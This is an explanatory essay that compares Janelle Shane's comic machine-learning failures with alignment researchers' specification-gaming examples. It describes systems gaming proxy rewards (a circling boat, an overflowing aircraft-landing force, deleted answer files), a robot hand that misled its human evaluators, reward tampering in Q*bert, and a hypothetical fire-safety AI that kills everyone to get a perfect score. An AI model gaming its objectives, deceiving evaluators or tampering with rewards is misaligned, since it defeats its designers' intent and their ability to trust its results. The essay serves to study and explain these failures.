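# Comic machine-learning failures: proof that AI is too stupid, or a warning about specification gaming?

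## The book, the lists and the examples they share

For decades, machine-learning researchers have swapped stories about systems that met every written requirement but did nothing anyone wanted. In one, a simulated robot covers ground by falling over. In another, a sorting program that has been automatically repaired returns an empty list, which counts as sorted because it has no items out of order.

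In 2018 and 2019 these stories reached two different audiences. Janelle Shane, an optics scientist who writes about AI for general readers, told them on her blog, in a TED talk and in her book *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* to argue that AI is dangerous because it is not smart enough. Victoria Krakovna, who works on AI safety at DeepMind, put many of them on a public list of examples of "specification gaming", which is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what its designer intended. Alignment researchers, who study how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people actually have, cite such cases as a warning because they expect the problem to grow as AI becomes more capable. The diagnosis matters because better AI would fix the problem Shane describes but might make specification gaming worse.

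### Stating a goal instead of a method

In ordinary programming, a person writes down the steps and the computer carries them out. In her TED talk, *The Danger of AI is Weirder Than You Think*, Shane gives the example of a heap of robot parts that has to get from point A to point B. A conventional programmer would write instructions for joining the parts into a body with legs, and then for moving the legs. Someone using machine learning writes down only the goal, and the computer searches for a way to reach it by trial and error. Shane's blog, AI Weirdness, lists everyday uses of the same approach, such as face recognition, translation and choosing which advertisement to show.

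The designer has to express the goal as an objective, a quantity that a computer can calculate and that training pushes up or down. Each attempted solution gets a score, and the procedure keeps or strengthens whatever improves the score. Anything the designer wants but leaves out of the score has no influence on the search.

In an evolutionary algorithm, the objective is called the fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares the process to a horse breeder mating the fastest horses. The computer starts with a population of candidates, each with a data structure that serves as its genome. It runs and scores every candidate, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats the process with the offspring. In the paper's example, a researcher who wants to breed a stable gait for a legged robot might score each controller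 by how far the robot walks before it falls. A run can take thousands of generations. Adrian Thompson's took 5,000 to evolve a circuit that could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one.

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in a game or simulated world and receives a reward for some outcomes. Training adjusts the agent so that the actions that led to reward become more likely. In Atari video games, a common test, the reward is the game score. The agent is usually a neural network, a web of simple calculations with adjustable weights, often millions of them. It takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs a move.

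Much of Shane's own work uses algorithms whose objective is to imitate a set of examples. She and a group of coders from Kealing Middle School fed an algorithm more than 1,600 existing ice cream flavours, and it suggested names such as "Pumpkin Trash Break". A list of paint colours led to "Turdly". Shane wanted attractive names, but she explains that the task she had set was to reproduce the kinds of letter combinations in the original list. The data did not mark any words as ones to avoid.

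Few of the things people want are easy to measure, so designers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in, such as distance covered for walking well. Lehman and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good guide to the goal once it becomes the target of optimisation. Among robots that already walk, distance separates the good walkers from the bad ones. But a search through every possible body and movement will also find some that cover distance without walking, and these score just as well.

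### The tower that fell over

In 1994 Karl Sims published his work on evolving creatures in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Each creature was made of connected blocks, with a small neural network that took signals from its limbs and set the torque at its joints. Sims's program varied the body and the network together. He hoped the creatures would evolve limbs, or perhaps a snake-like crawl, and he scored their fitness by average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds.

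Lehman and colleagues say the first attempts produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some added a somersault, which kept them moving forward for longer.

A rough calculation shows why being tall raised a creature's score. Take a uniform rigid pole of height *h* that tips over about its foot without slipping. Its centre of mass starts directly above the foot and ends up *h*/2 to one side, so its average horizontal speed over ten seconds is *h*/20 per second. Doubling the height doubles the score. The pole's potential energy, *mgh*/2, all turns into motion, and the tip of a three-metre pole hits the ground at √(3*gh*), a little over nine metres per second. Sims's creatures were not uniform poles, and a somersault would beat these figures, but greater height would still raise the score.

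Legs are harder to evolve than height because a leg adds little to the score until several joints push in a workable order, whereas a slightly taller body scores slightly better straight away. Selection favours whatever scores better now, so the population grows taller long before any creature in it can walk. Each creature also began its trial already standing, and the fitness function made no deduction for the energy this gave it. Sims therefore had to give every creature time at the start of the simulation to use up that energy before rewarding motion, by which point a tower would already have fallen.

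Shane describes the task more loosely. In her blog post the robot has to travel as quickly as possible, and in her talk it has to reach point B, which was not part of Sims's measure. Neither change affects the point of the story.

Shane might say that a program with no idea what walking is did exactly what it was asked to do. An alignment researcher would say that the search satisfied the literal specification of its objective but missed the intended outcome, which is close to the definition later given in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). These accounts hardly conflict. Shane told the TED audience that the danger of AI lies in its doing "exactly what we ask it to do", a line that either camp could use. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, includes both readings when it introduces such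 solutions as "creative (or dumb)".

### The people and the dates

Shane works outside AI. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes her as a research scientist in Colorado who makes computer-controlled holograms for studying the brain. She first worked with the kind of algorithm behind the tower as a student, when she started out in a group that worked on genetic algorithms, a branch of evolutionary computation. Posts on her blog, AI Weirdness, from July 2015 are about 3D printing and the free snacks that came with laboratory equipment. The machine-learning posts date from about 2016. In an early experiment, she trained a neural network on 30 megabytes of cookbook recipes and published the ingredients it made up.

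Krakovna came to the subject as an AI researcher. According to the Future of Life Institute's page *Victoria Krakovna*, she has a doctorate in statistics and machine learning from Harvard, with a thesis on interpretable models, and her work at DeepMind is on how to set good incentives for advanced AI. She also helped to found the institute, a non-profit concerned with technological risks to humanity. According to the speaker's biography in Tufts University's *Paradigms of AI alignment*, people often know her for the specification gaming list.

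The texts came out close together. In March 2018 Lehman and his co-authors released their paper, a collection of first-hand stories from people who work with evolutionary algorithms; its later version has 32 anecdotes. They wanted to show biologists, among others, that evolution in a computer can be as inventive as evolution in nature, not to mock the algorithms or raise an alarm. They sorted the stories accordingly into four groups: badly chosen fitness functions, bugs that evolution exposed, legitimate solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected, and cases where digital evolution arrived at something already found in nature. So about half of the paper's plan has nothing to do with objectives going wrong.

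Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI* followed on her blog on 2 April 2018. It merged several earlier lists, including ones by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, into a table of 30 examples, with a form for anyone to submit more. A copy saved by a third party in April 2024, titled *Specification Gaming Examples*, has about 60.

Shane's post "When algorithms surprise us" is dated 13 April 2018, eleven days after Krakovna's. Shane spoke at the TED conference in Vancouver on 18 April 2019. *Play* (2019), TED's notes on the event, describes her session of talks and technology demonstrations as covering a thrilling, sometimes frightening and often hilarious world of technology. Her book came out on 5 November 2019. Its title is a chat-up line generated by a neural network that she had trained on such lines. In the book, she condenses her view into five principles of AI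 weirdness.

### Which examples appear where

Several of the shared stories resemble that of the tower. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some scored well by being tall and standing still. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and the search produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which kicked its foot into the air as it toppled. Sims's swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that errors in the physics calculation added up and propelled them. In a simulation of soft robots by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the program used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Very small creatures could therefore sink into the floor between steps, and the force that pushed them back out moved them along.

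In other cases the flaw was in software that did not involve a robot. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake aircraft gently on a carrier deck. Some solutions applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing. An evolutionary algorithm run by a team at the University of Freiburg found a sequence of moves in the Atari game *Q\*bert* after which the platforms blinked, the level never ended and the points kept coming. The best known score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

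The table covers Shane's 2018 post and 2019 talk, the paper, and the 2024 copy of the list.

| Example | AI Weirdness post or TED talk | Lehman and colleagues | *Specification Gaming Examples* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower that falls instead of walking | post, talk | yes | yes |
| "Jumper" that flips a long pole | post | yes | yes |
| Twitching for free energy | post, talk | yes | yes |
| Vibrating against the floor | post, talk | yes | yes |
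| Clapping body parts together to fly | post | yes | yes |
| Aircraft landing with an overflowing force | post | yes | yes |
| Empty list that counts as sorted | post | yes | yes |
| Deleted answer files | post | yes | yes |
| Tic-tac-toe move that crashes opponents | post | yes | yes |
| *Q\*bert* blinking platforms | post | yes | yes |
| *Doom* player whose enemies never fire | post | no | yes |
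| Robot that grows very long legs | talk | no | yes |
| Digital organisms that "play dead" in a test | no | yes | yes |
| Boat that circles for points and never finishes the race | no | no | yes |
| Sheep detector that responds to grass | post | no | no |
| Unfortunate paint colours | talk | no | no |

Of the twelve examples in Shane's post on AI Weirdness, ten are in the paper and eleven are on the list. Only the sheep detector, which labelled empty green fields as containing sheep, is in neither. Most of her material came from the paper, a 2018 collection of dozens of anecdotes, which her post recommends. Fourteen of the entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* also draw on the paper, giving Lehman and colleagues as their source or credit.

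Four of those entries (falling, clapping, floor collisions and pole vaulting) also credit Shane. The dates do not show whether Krakovna took them from Shane's post. The list went up before the post did, but the copy with the credits dates from six years after the original, so the credits could have been added in any revision. An example could also appear in both places without either having taken it from the other. For the *Doom* player, the list credits David Ha, one of the researchers who built it, and the long-legged robot is also Ha's experiment. The texts do share a stock of examples, many of them gathered in the paper and all of them based on older experiments. The tower, for example, appears in three collections but comes from one experiment by one researcher.

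The examples that only Shane uses come from systems that learned from data, by recognising pictures or imitating names, and went wrong because of what the data contained or lacked. Krakovna's list is about systems that score well on an objective in a way nobody intended, and some of its entries would suit a comic talk less well. In one, a robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that the human evaluator thought it had grasped the object.

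The two accounts differ on details of the examples they share. Shane attributes the swimmers' free energy to rounding errors, while Lehman and colleagues trace it to a crude method of numerical integration that lost accuracy during fast motion. She has the sorting algorithm delete the list, but in their account the repaired program returned an empty list every time. The accounts differ most on the answer files. Shane's post says an algorithm found where the correct answers were stored and deleted them to get a perfect score, which suggests a plan. In the paper, one program in an evolving population happened to delete the target files when it ran. The scoring code then had nothing to compare, so it gave full marks to that program and all its peers, although they were plainly still broken.

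## Shane's argument that AI is dangerous because it is not smart enough

The program that deleted its answer files got full marks and still could not do its job. Shane's worry about the AI of 2019 was of that kind: people were relying on systems that did well by some measure but had no grasp of what the measure was for. In her book she reduces the worry to five principles, which the magazine Outlook Business printed in an extract. In paraphrase they are:

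1. AI is dangerous because it is not smart enough, not because it is too smart.
2. It has about as much brainpower as a worm.
3. It does not really understand the problem that people want it to solve.
4. It will still do exactly what people tell it to do, or at least try its best.
5. It will take the path of least resistance.

Shane uses "AI" to mean machine learning. In a 2019 radio interview, Science Friday's *For Better Or Weirder*, she explained that she had to choose between machine learning, the AI of science fiction, and remote workers who type in the answers themselves. So the principles describe the products of the time, not every possible future AI.

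### From surface patterns to misplaced trust

Shane's argument starts with what these systems learn. Training strengthens any pattern in the data that improves the score, and the easiest patterns to learn are superficial. In Gizmodo's *What Makes AI So Weird, Good, and Evil*, an interview from the month the book came out, she recalls a network that imitated cookbook recipes. Its output called for shredded bourbon and included an instruction to take a pie out of the oven that had never been put in. In her TED talk, transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, she describes researchers who trained a network to recognise a fish called the tench. When they checked which part of a picture the network relied on, they found human fingers, because the tench is a trophy fish and many of the training photographs showed somebody holding it up.

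Shane concludes that such a system has no concept of its task. She told the TED audience that an AI that finds pedestrians in pictures has no idea of a pedestrian beyond a collection of lines and textures. A person with the same job would understand the request or ask what it meant. The fingers show only that detecting them was enough to score well on those photographs, which does not quite prove her point. A much more capable network might have relied on them too, since the scoring did not favour looking at the fish.

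This matters mainly because companies and public bodies were using such systems to help decide on loans, parole and job applications. Shane thinks the word "AI" encourages people to trust these systems too much. In *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, an interview with the science-fiction magazine Penumbric, she says that people who hear that an AI has judged a loan application may picture an intelligence equal or superior to their own. The system is closer to a spreadsheet weighing some variables, and it may be copying biased human decisions. Some sellers add to the confusion by promising that a system cannot be racist because nobody told it anyone's race, although a postal code can give much the same information.

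Shane argues that AI does damage when people give it a job it cannot do, or describe the job badly, and then fail to check the results. She says real AI is "not nearly smart enough" to acquire goals of its own and stop obeying, as AI does in films. She therefore recommends that people learn what AI can and cannot do, expect to find bias, and test for it, for instance by feeding a résumé sorter applications from candidates of different backgrounds.

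In the book, Shane claims that when an AI draws a cat or writes a joke, it makes the same sorts of mistakes as when it processes fingerprints or sorts medical images. The comic examples are useful because their mistakes are easier to see: anyone can tell that a cat shouldn't have six legs. She gives at least one medical example, an algorithm that Stanford researchers trained to recognise skin cancer. It turned out to be detecting rulers, because many of the training pictures included one for scale. This makes her claim plausible, but one case hardly shows that errors in drawing cats are a reliable guide to errors in medicine.

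Her argument also rests on a forecast that AI will not soon become smarter than people and take over. On Science Friday, she sided with the researchers who did not expect this "in our lifetimes", and she told Penumbric that it might be many decades or many hundreds of years away. She added that a fully human-level system would have some capacity to correct its own biases, whereas current algorithms would carry out even the most ludicrous instructions.

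### The paint colours

Shane's list of paint names is the purest example of learning from the surface. Networks like the one she used learn by predicting the next letter, comparing the prediction with the real text and adjusting. Besides "Turdly", hers came up with "Sindis Poop", "Suffer" and "Gray Pubic". These are all plausible as strings of letters. "Turdly", for example, opens like "turquoise" and ends like "friendly". It is a bad paint name because of what a customer would think of on reading it, which the training score did not measure.

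Shane told the TED audience that the network had technically done what she asked. She is right that the task was the wrong one, but the network also wasn't very good at it. Manufacturers don't give paints names like "Turdly", so a program that imitated the list really well would seldom have produced one, even without knowing what any word meant.

The example supports Shane's claims about learning and understanding, but it is irrelevant to her claims about trust because nobody would have printed these names on a tin without reading them first.

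### Amazon's résumé sorter

In a higher-stakes case from Shane's talk, Amazon trained an algorithm on the résumés of people it had hired. The algorithm learned to avoid candidates who had gone to women's colleges or had the word "women" in their résumés, and Amazon had to give up on it after finding this out. Shane's moral was that the AI did not know it was not supposed to copy this human habit.

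Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five anonymous sources who knew the project. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The tool gave candidates between one and five stars. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". The verbs support Shane's argument best, because they are such a superficial sign of engineering ability.

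Dastin reports that the models looked for patterns in résumés submitted to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men, whereas Shane says the algorithm copied biased hiring decisions. A mostly male applicant pool could have skewed the models even if Amazon had judged every applicant fairly, and nothing in Dastin's report rules out this explanation.

Amazon had noticed the bias by 2015 but did not end the project then. It edited the programs to treat those particular terms neutrally, though they could still have discriminated in other ways. It disbanded the team by the start of 2017, after executives had lost hope for the project. The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Dastin's sources described its results as almost random. This failure supports the first principle better than the discrimination does, because a sorter that cannot pick out qualified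 candidates is not smart enough by any standard.

Misplaced trust is harder to find in this case. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The case does show a strong wish to trust such a system. One source told Dastin that everyone wanted a "holy grail" that would take in 100 résumés and "spit out the top five". Amazon held back, perhaps because the results were bad enough for people to notice.

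### The 2016 Tesla crash

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove under the trailer of a truck that was turning across its path near Williston, Florida. The driver, who had switched on the car's Autopilot, died. Shane explains the crash in the book and the talk as a failure of image recognition. The driver was using Autopilot on city streets instead of the highways it was made for. The AI had learned to recognise trucks on highways, where they appear from behind. It apparently classified this truck, seen from the side, as a road sign, which would be safe to drive under.

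Shane was wrong to place the crash on city streets, but right that the driver was using Autopilot where Tesla had told owners not to. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), places the crash on US Highway 27A, a four-lane road with a wide median and a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. The car was doing 74. The road had ordinary junctions, and Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways that traffic enters and leaves by ramps.

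The road sign explanation probably came from Tesla. Soon after news of the crash broke, Elon Musk, its chief executive, tweeted that the radar tunes out objects such as overhead signs so that the car does not brake needlessly. Good Morning America reported the remark, and The Jakarta Post's *Tesla working on Autopilot radar changes after crash* (2016) noted that the tweet was no longer on Twitter. Later that July, according to *Tesla looking at cameras, radar in Florida crash* (2016), the company gave Senate staff two theories. Either the cameras and the radar both missed the trailer, or the cameras missed it and the computer dismissed the radar signal as false, possibly attributing it to an overpass or a sign.

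Neither theory matches Shane's account, in which an image recogniser detected the truck but mislabelled it. If confusion with a sign played any part, it was through a radar filter. Tesla said publicly that Autopilot had not detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. Investigators found no record that the system had identified the truck, and the images they recovered from the car's camera were unrelated to the crash. Shane's version remains possible, but none of these accounts supports it.

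Her more general point, that the system was made for traffic seen from behind, still holds. The car's collision system looked for vehicles ahead in the same lane. If the camera picked up something it could not classify as a vehicle, the radar had to detect it too before the emergency brakes came on. The NTSB concluded that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. None of the other manufacturers that regulators asked had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in models up to 2016. The limitation came from the system's design, and the investigators did not trace it to the pictures in any training set.

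The NTSB's findings also support Shane's argument in a way she doesn't mention. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, but detected the car driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The instrument panel displayed seven prompts to hold the wheel. He last touched the controls nearly two minutes before the crash, to set the cruising speed, although he and the truck driver had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The NTSB criticised Autopilot's design for allowing him to disengage for so long. He trusted a limited system too far, and its maker let him, which is very much the danger Shane describes, whether or not the road sign played a part.

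### Doing exactly what people ask

In her first principle, Shane faults AI for lacking intelligence, but in her fourth and fifth she credits it with following instructions to the letter by the easiest route, which sounds like a form of competence. In the TED talk, she drops the first principle's wording and says the danger is that AI does exactly what people ask. It seems odd to call a system dangerous both because it is too stupid for a job and because it does the job exactly as asked.

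Being smart can mean working out what somebody wants or finding something that scores well. In interviews, Shane denies that AI can do the first but grants that it can do some of the second. She told Science Friday that the narrower the problem, the smarter an AI seems, and that game-playing programs had astonished chess and Go experts with beautiful new strategies. She told Gizmodo that exploiting flaws in a simulation doesn't take much sophistication, since simple programs did it too.

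On this reading, literal obedience is itself stupid, because a system that understood an instruction's purpose would question a bad one. The programme's host, Ira Flatow, raised the case of an Uber self-driving car that had killed a pedestrian. He said nobody had designed the software to allow for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Shane replied that this was "a heck of a thing to tell a self-driving car", and that such systems lack the common sense to see the problem.

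This resolves the contradiction but leaves two faults that need different fixes. If a system cannot find a good solution, it needs more skill or better data. If it finds a good solution to the wrong problem, somebody has to restate the problem, because more skill at searching may only help it solve the wrong one more thoroughly. The words "or at least it will try its best" make the fourth principle cover both faults. The book's title is an example of too little skill. Shane said that the network was not quite capable of picking up the innuendo and bad puns in the chat-up lines, and produced something sweet and direct instead.

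She also assumes that a system which understood a request would act on that understanding. Human employees mostly do, because they care about keeping the job or pleasing the person who asked. A trained system, however, does what its training rewarded. If the score leaves out the designer's purpose, a system could in principle represent that purpose and still gain nothing by serving it. Shane can ignore this possibility while she is discussing systems with roughly the brainpower of a worm, but it matters to anyone who applies her diagnosis to more capable ones.

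The book uses a hypothetical to show where literal obedience can lead. A simulated AI evolves to keep people out of a hazardous hallway during a fire, and the best strategy it finds is to kill everyone so that no one can enter. If there are 100 people in the building and the AI loses a point for each one who enters the hallway, alarms and signs might turn back 95 of them, for a score of minus five. Killing everyone would score zero, the highest possible score.

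The AI in this story is certainly stupid in Shane's sense, rather than rebellious, because it does not understand that the goal was to save lives. But a more powerful search would still not save anyone, because it would only find the perfect score more reliably. To fix the problem, the designer would have to include deaths in the score.

### The cake and the aircraft

In April 2018 Shane had been more optimistic about the risk of AI killing people. She ended her post on AI Weirdness by saying that "kill all humans" is, fortunately, "really really hard". If baking an unbelievably delicious cake also solves the problem and is easier, machine learning will produce the cake. The example is a joke, but it contains a reassuring argument based on her principle of least resistance. Exterminating humanity would take enormous effort, so a search that settles for the easiest solution will find something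 else first.

A hypothetical search tries solutions at random and stops at the first one that gets full marks. The same rule can apply to the aircraft-landing program from Feldt's 1997 experiment, which Shane describes earlier in her post.

| Problem | Solution | Chance of finding it on any one attempt (invented) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The joke | Bake a cake | 1 in 1,000 | harmless |
| The joke | Kill all humans | 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 | lethal |
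| Landing an aircraft | Brake gently | 1 in 1,000,000 | safe |
| Landing an aircraft | Apply a force too large to store | 1 in 100 | lethal |

If one solution turns up with probability *p* on each attempt and another with probability *q*, the chance that the first appears before the second is *p*/(*p* + *q*). For the cake, this is about 0.999999999. Even if the gap between the two probabilities were much smaller, the cake would still appear first nearly every time.

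But this argument only works if the cake solves the problem as well as killing everyone does. In the burning building, a cake in another room might lure 95 people away from the hallway, but killing everyone would keep out all 100. A search that stops at a good result would settle for the cake, but one that keeps looking for the highest possible score will eventually abandon it, after around a trillion attempts with these figures. The joke also leaves out every harm that is easier than extermination. Bolting all the doors would keep people out of the hallway too, but would trap them in the fire. If one attempt in ten finds that solution, the search will reach it before the cake about 99 times in 100.

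The aircraft program needs no such additions. It got a perfect landing score by applying a force so large that the stored number rolled over. Shane introduces it as one of the "more chilling" examples and writes, "The pilot would die but, hey, perfect score."

The fatal answer might come first because a controller only has to produce a big enough number to overflow the storage, whereas braking gently requires it to suit the force to the aircraft as it slows down. On the invented figures, the search would find the overflow before the gentle landing 9,999 times in 10,000. The rule that picks the cake would also pick the solution that kills the pilot, because it contains no term for harm. Shane is right to say "fortunately", since which solution is easy depends on accidents of the set-up, in this case how much room a programmer had left for a number.

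The joke still has a good defence. The aircraft program killed one imaginary pilot by exploiting a bug in a simulation. Killing everyone on Earth is a vastly larger task, in a world where people notice and fight back. If the force on physical brakes gets too large, it visibly tears the aircraft apart instead of rolling over to zero. Shane touches on this difference in the same post when she remarks that if the universe were a simulation, some microbe would have learned to exploit its flaws. In billions of years, evolution has not found in real physics the free energy that simulated swimmers got by twitching. The joke also begins with an "if" and directly follows a warning that programmers must be "very very careful" about which problem their algorithms are solving, so Shane was not telling readers to relax.

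The defence works for physics but less well for scores, which are numbers in a computer even when the consequences are real. Shane's own talk contains a counterexample. The algorithms that recommend content on Facebook and YouTube are designed to increase clicks and views, and she says that one way they found to do this was to recommend conspiracy theories and bigotry. The viewers were real, and the harmful route was an easy one. The principle of least resistance offers no protection against harms of that size. It protects people from extermination only to the extent that exterminating humanity is too hard for AI. It was far too hard in 2018, but the margin shrinks as AI becomes more capable.

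## The alignment researchers' argument that the same behaviour is a warning

Shane thought that a fully human-level AI would be somewhat able to correct its own errors. Alignment researchers drew nearly the opposite conclusion from many of the same stories. They saw the tower that fell over as a good solution to a badly stated problem, and expected a stronger program to be better at finding such solutions.

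Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave an early version of the argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended. They thought that talk of superintelligence could make the discussion needlessly speculative, so they kept to the machine learning of the day. One of the five problems they described was reward hacking, in which an easy solution formally satisfies the designer's written objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Their running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which can shut its eyes if it is rewarded for not seeing any mess, or make more messes if it is rewarded for each one it cleans up.

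Six months later Amodei had a real case to write about.

### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

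The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Clark and Amodei also make the stronger claim that the agent scored more than anyone can by completing the course in the normal way. If so, racing would have scored lower than circling however much the agent practised, and a lack of skill doesn't explain why it circled.

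As a hypothetical example, suppose a run lasts 100 seconds, long enough to finish the course. The course has 50 targets worth ten points each, and crossing the finish line earns nothing, so a player who hits every target scores 500. In the lagoon, the three targets reappear every five seconds. An agent that circles in time with them makes 20 circuits at 30 points each and scores 600, or 20% more.

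The designer could add a bonus for finishing, which on these numbers would have to exceed 100 points. But if a run can last 200 seconds, circling earns 1,200 points while the race is still worth 500, so the bonus has to exceed 700. A designer thinking about boat racing could easily overlook that the bonus needed depends on how long the game runs.

### Proxy reward and true reward

Clark and Amodei presented the boat as an example of a general problem with proxies, which can be stated formally. Let *b* be a behaviour, such as a way of steering the boat. *P*(*b*) is the proxy reward, the number that training increases. *T*(*b*) is the true reward, which measures how well *b* serves the designer's purpose. Nobody has written *T* down, and training never uses it. Training searches *S*, the set of everything the system could do, for the *b* with the highest *P*(*b*).

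The designer chose *P* while thinking of a smaller set of behaviours, *D*. The two rewards agree within *D*, meaning that if *P*(*b*₁) is greater than *P*(*b*₂), then *T*(*b*₁) is greater than *T*(*b*₂). They may not agree in the rest of *S*. In the invented boat race, *D* contains the ways of going round the course.

| Behaviour | In *D*? | Proxy reward | What the designer cares about |
|---|---|---|---|
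| Slow race, hitting 30 targets | yes | 300 | finishes last |
| Fast race, hitting all 50 targets | yes | 500 | finishes first |
| Circling in the lagoon | no | 600 | never finishes |

A designer who compared only the two races would conclude that points were an excellent measure. Without the lagoon, the designer would have got a fast boat and never learned that the two rewards could favour different behaviour.

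Other researchers describe the same idea in different terms. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reward an agent observes from the reward its designers intended. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the written objective) and the revealed specification (what the system actually does). Most proxies don't match the true objective perfectly even within *D*. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, uses a reference distribution of behaviours instead of a fixed set, and counts it as reward hacking when pursuing the proxy makes a system do worse by the true objective outside that distribution. He therefore proposes letting the system pursue the proxy while keeping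 it close to the reference behaviour.

Goodhart's law explains why a proxy can look sound until training starts. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that, in ordinary use, a cleaning robot uses more bleach the more it cleans. This correlation holds because the robots the designer watched were using the bleach to clean. Once the robot is rewarded for bleach consumption itself, it can earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain, and the correlation disappears.

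The law came from economics, but it also applies to animals. Rudner and Toner retell the story of a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish by bringing rubbish to its handler. The dolphin kept a store of rubbish in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces, which earned it more fish.

Still, many proxies work well. Rudner and Toner point out that machine learning has often made the greatest progress on tasks where a good-enough proxy is easy to find, such as predicting the next word of a text as a stand-in for replying sensibly. Alignment researchers therefore need some reason, beyond the fact that designers use proxies, to think that competent people will often choose bad ones.

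### The Lego brick and the robot hand

In a DeepMind experiment described in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The obvious reward, one point for a stacked brick and nothing for anything else, leaves the agent little room to score without doing the task. But the arm and its fingers had nine joints, and random movements almost never end with one brick on top of another, so the agent learned nothing from that reward alone.

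The researchers therefore gave the agent smaller rewards for steps along the way, a technique called reward shaping. In the final version, the agent received 0.25 once the brick was at least three centimetres above the table, which the researchers thought was "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". At an earlier stage of the design, they had measured the brick's position from the wrong point, and the agent got the reward for grasping by flipping the brick over. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is well above the table when the brick is upside down.

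In another version, the arm did not stack the brick, because letting go would have ended the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began.

Popov and colleagues were experts working on a task that a small child could describe, and they had reason to depart from the obvious objective. Their mistakes were temporary, and the finished system stacked the brick in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. They also found a way to return to the simple reward, by starting the agent at points along the path of a controller that could already do the task. This counts a little against the warning, since a better training method let them drop a proxy that was easy to get wrong.

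Having a person judge the results is another way to avoid hand-written rewards. Clark and Amodei suggested in 2016 that a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes such a method, developed with DeepMind's safety team. The agent starts by acting at random. From time to time, a person watches two video clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. A program then looks for the reward function that best explains the person's choices, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to increase that reward. As the agent improves, the system shows the person more pairs of clips, choosing those for which its prediction of the better clip is least certain.

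*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the formal version. A person's choice between two clips replaces the reward from the environment, and the agent tries to produce the behaviour the person prefers while asking as few questions as possible. The method worked well on a backflip, which is easy to judge but hard to define. A simulated robot learned one from about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick and got a less elegant flip.

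However, the learned reward is also a proxy, in this case for what a person can make out in a video. The robot hand on Krakovna's list, which hovered in front of an object instead of grasping it, came from this research. Its evaluators could reward only what looked like grasping from one angle. OpenAI says that the agent's policy tricked the evaluators, but the agent could learn this behaviour without knowing that evaluators existed, by repeating what they had approved. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped people to judge depth.

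OpenAI concluded that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct. This limit is narrower than the one on hand-written rewards, because a person watching the boat would have noticed the fire.

### Gaming a score and tampering with it

In the boat race, the game counted points correctly, but the mistake was to reward them. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with how the reward is computed or stored. Everitt and colleagues give a partly real example. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run any code by making a particular sequence of moves, so a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score. Choosing a better measure would not help, because the agent could set that number too.

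The Atari game *Q\*bert* shows both the difference and the difficulty of applying it. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes two strategies that an evolutionary algorithm discovered in the game. In one, the agent stops trying to complete the level and waits until an enemy is right beside it. It then jumps off the platform, and the enemy follows it to its death. The agent loses a life but gains enough points from the kill to earn another, so it can repeat the manoeuvre over and over. On this account, the score worked as the game's programmers had written it but was a poor measure of playing the game, as in the boat race.

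Krakovna classes the other strategy, the one with the blinking platforms, as tampering, because the points came from a fault in how the programmers had implemented the score.

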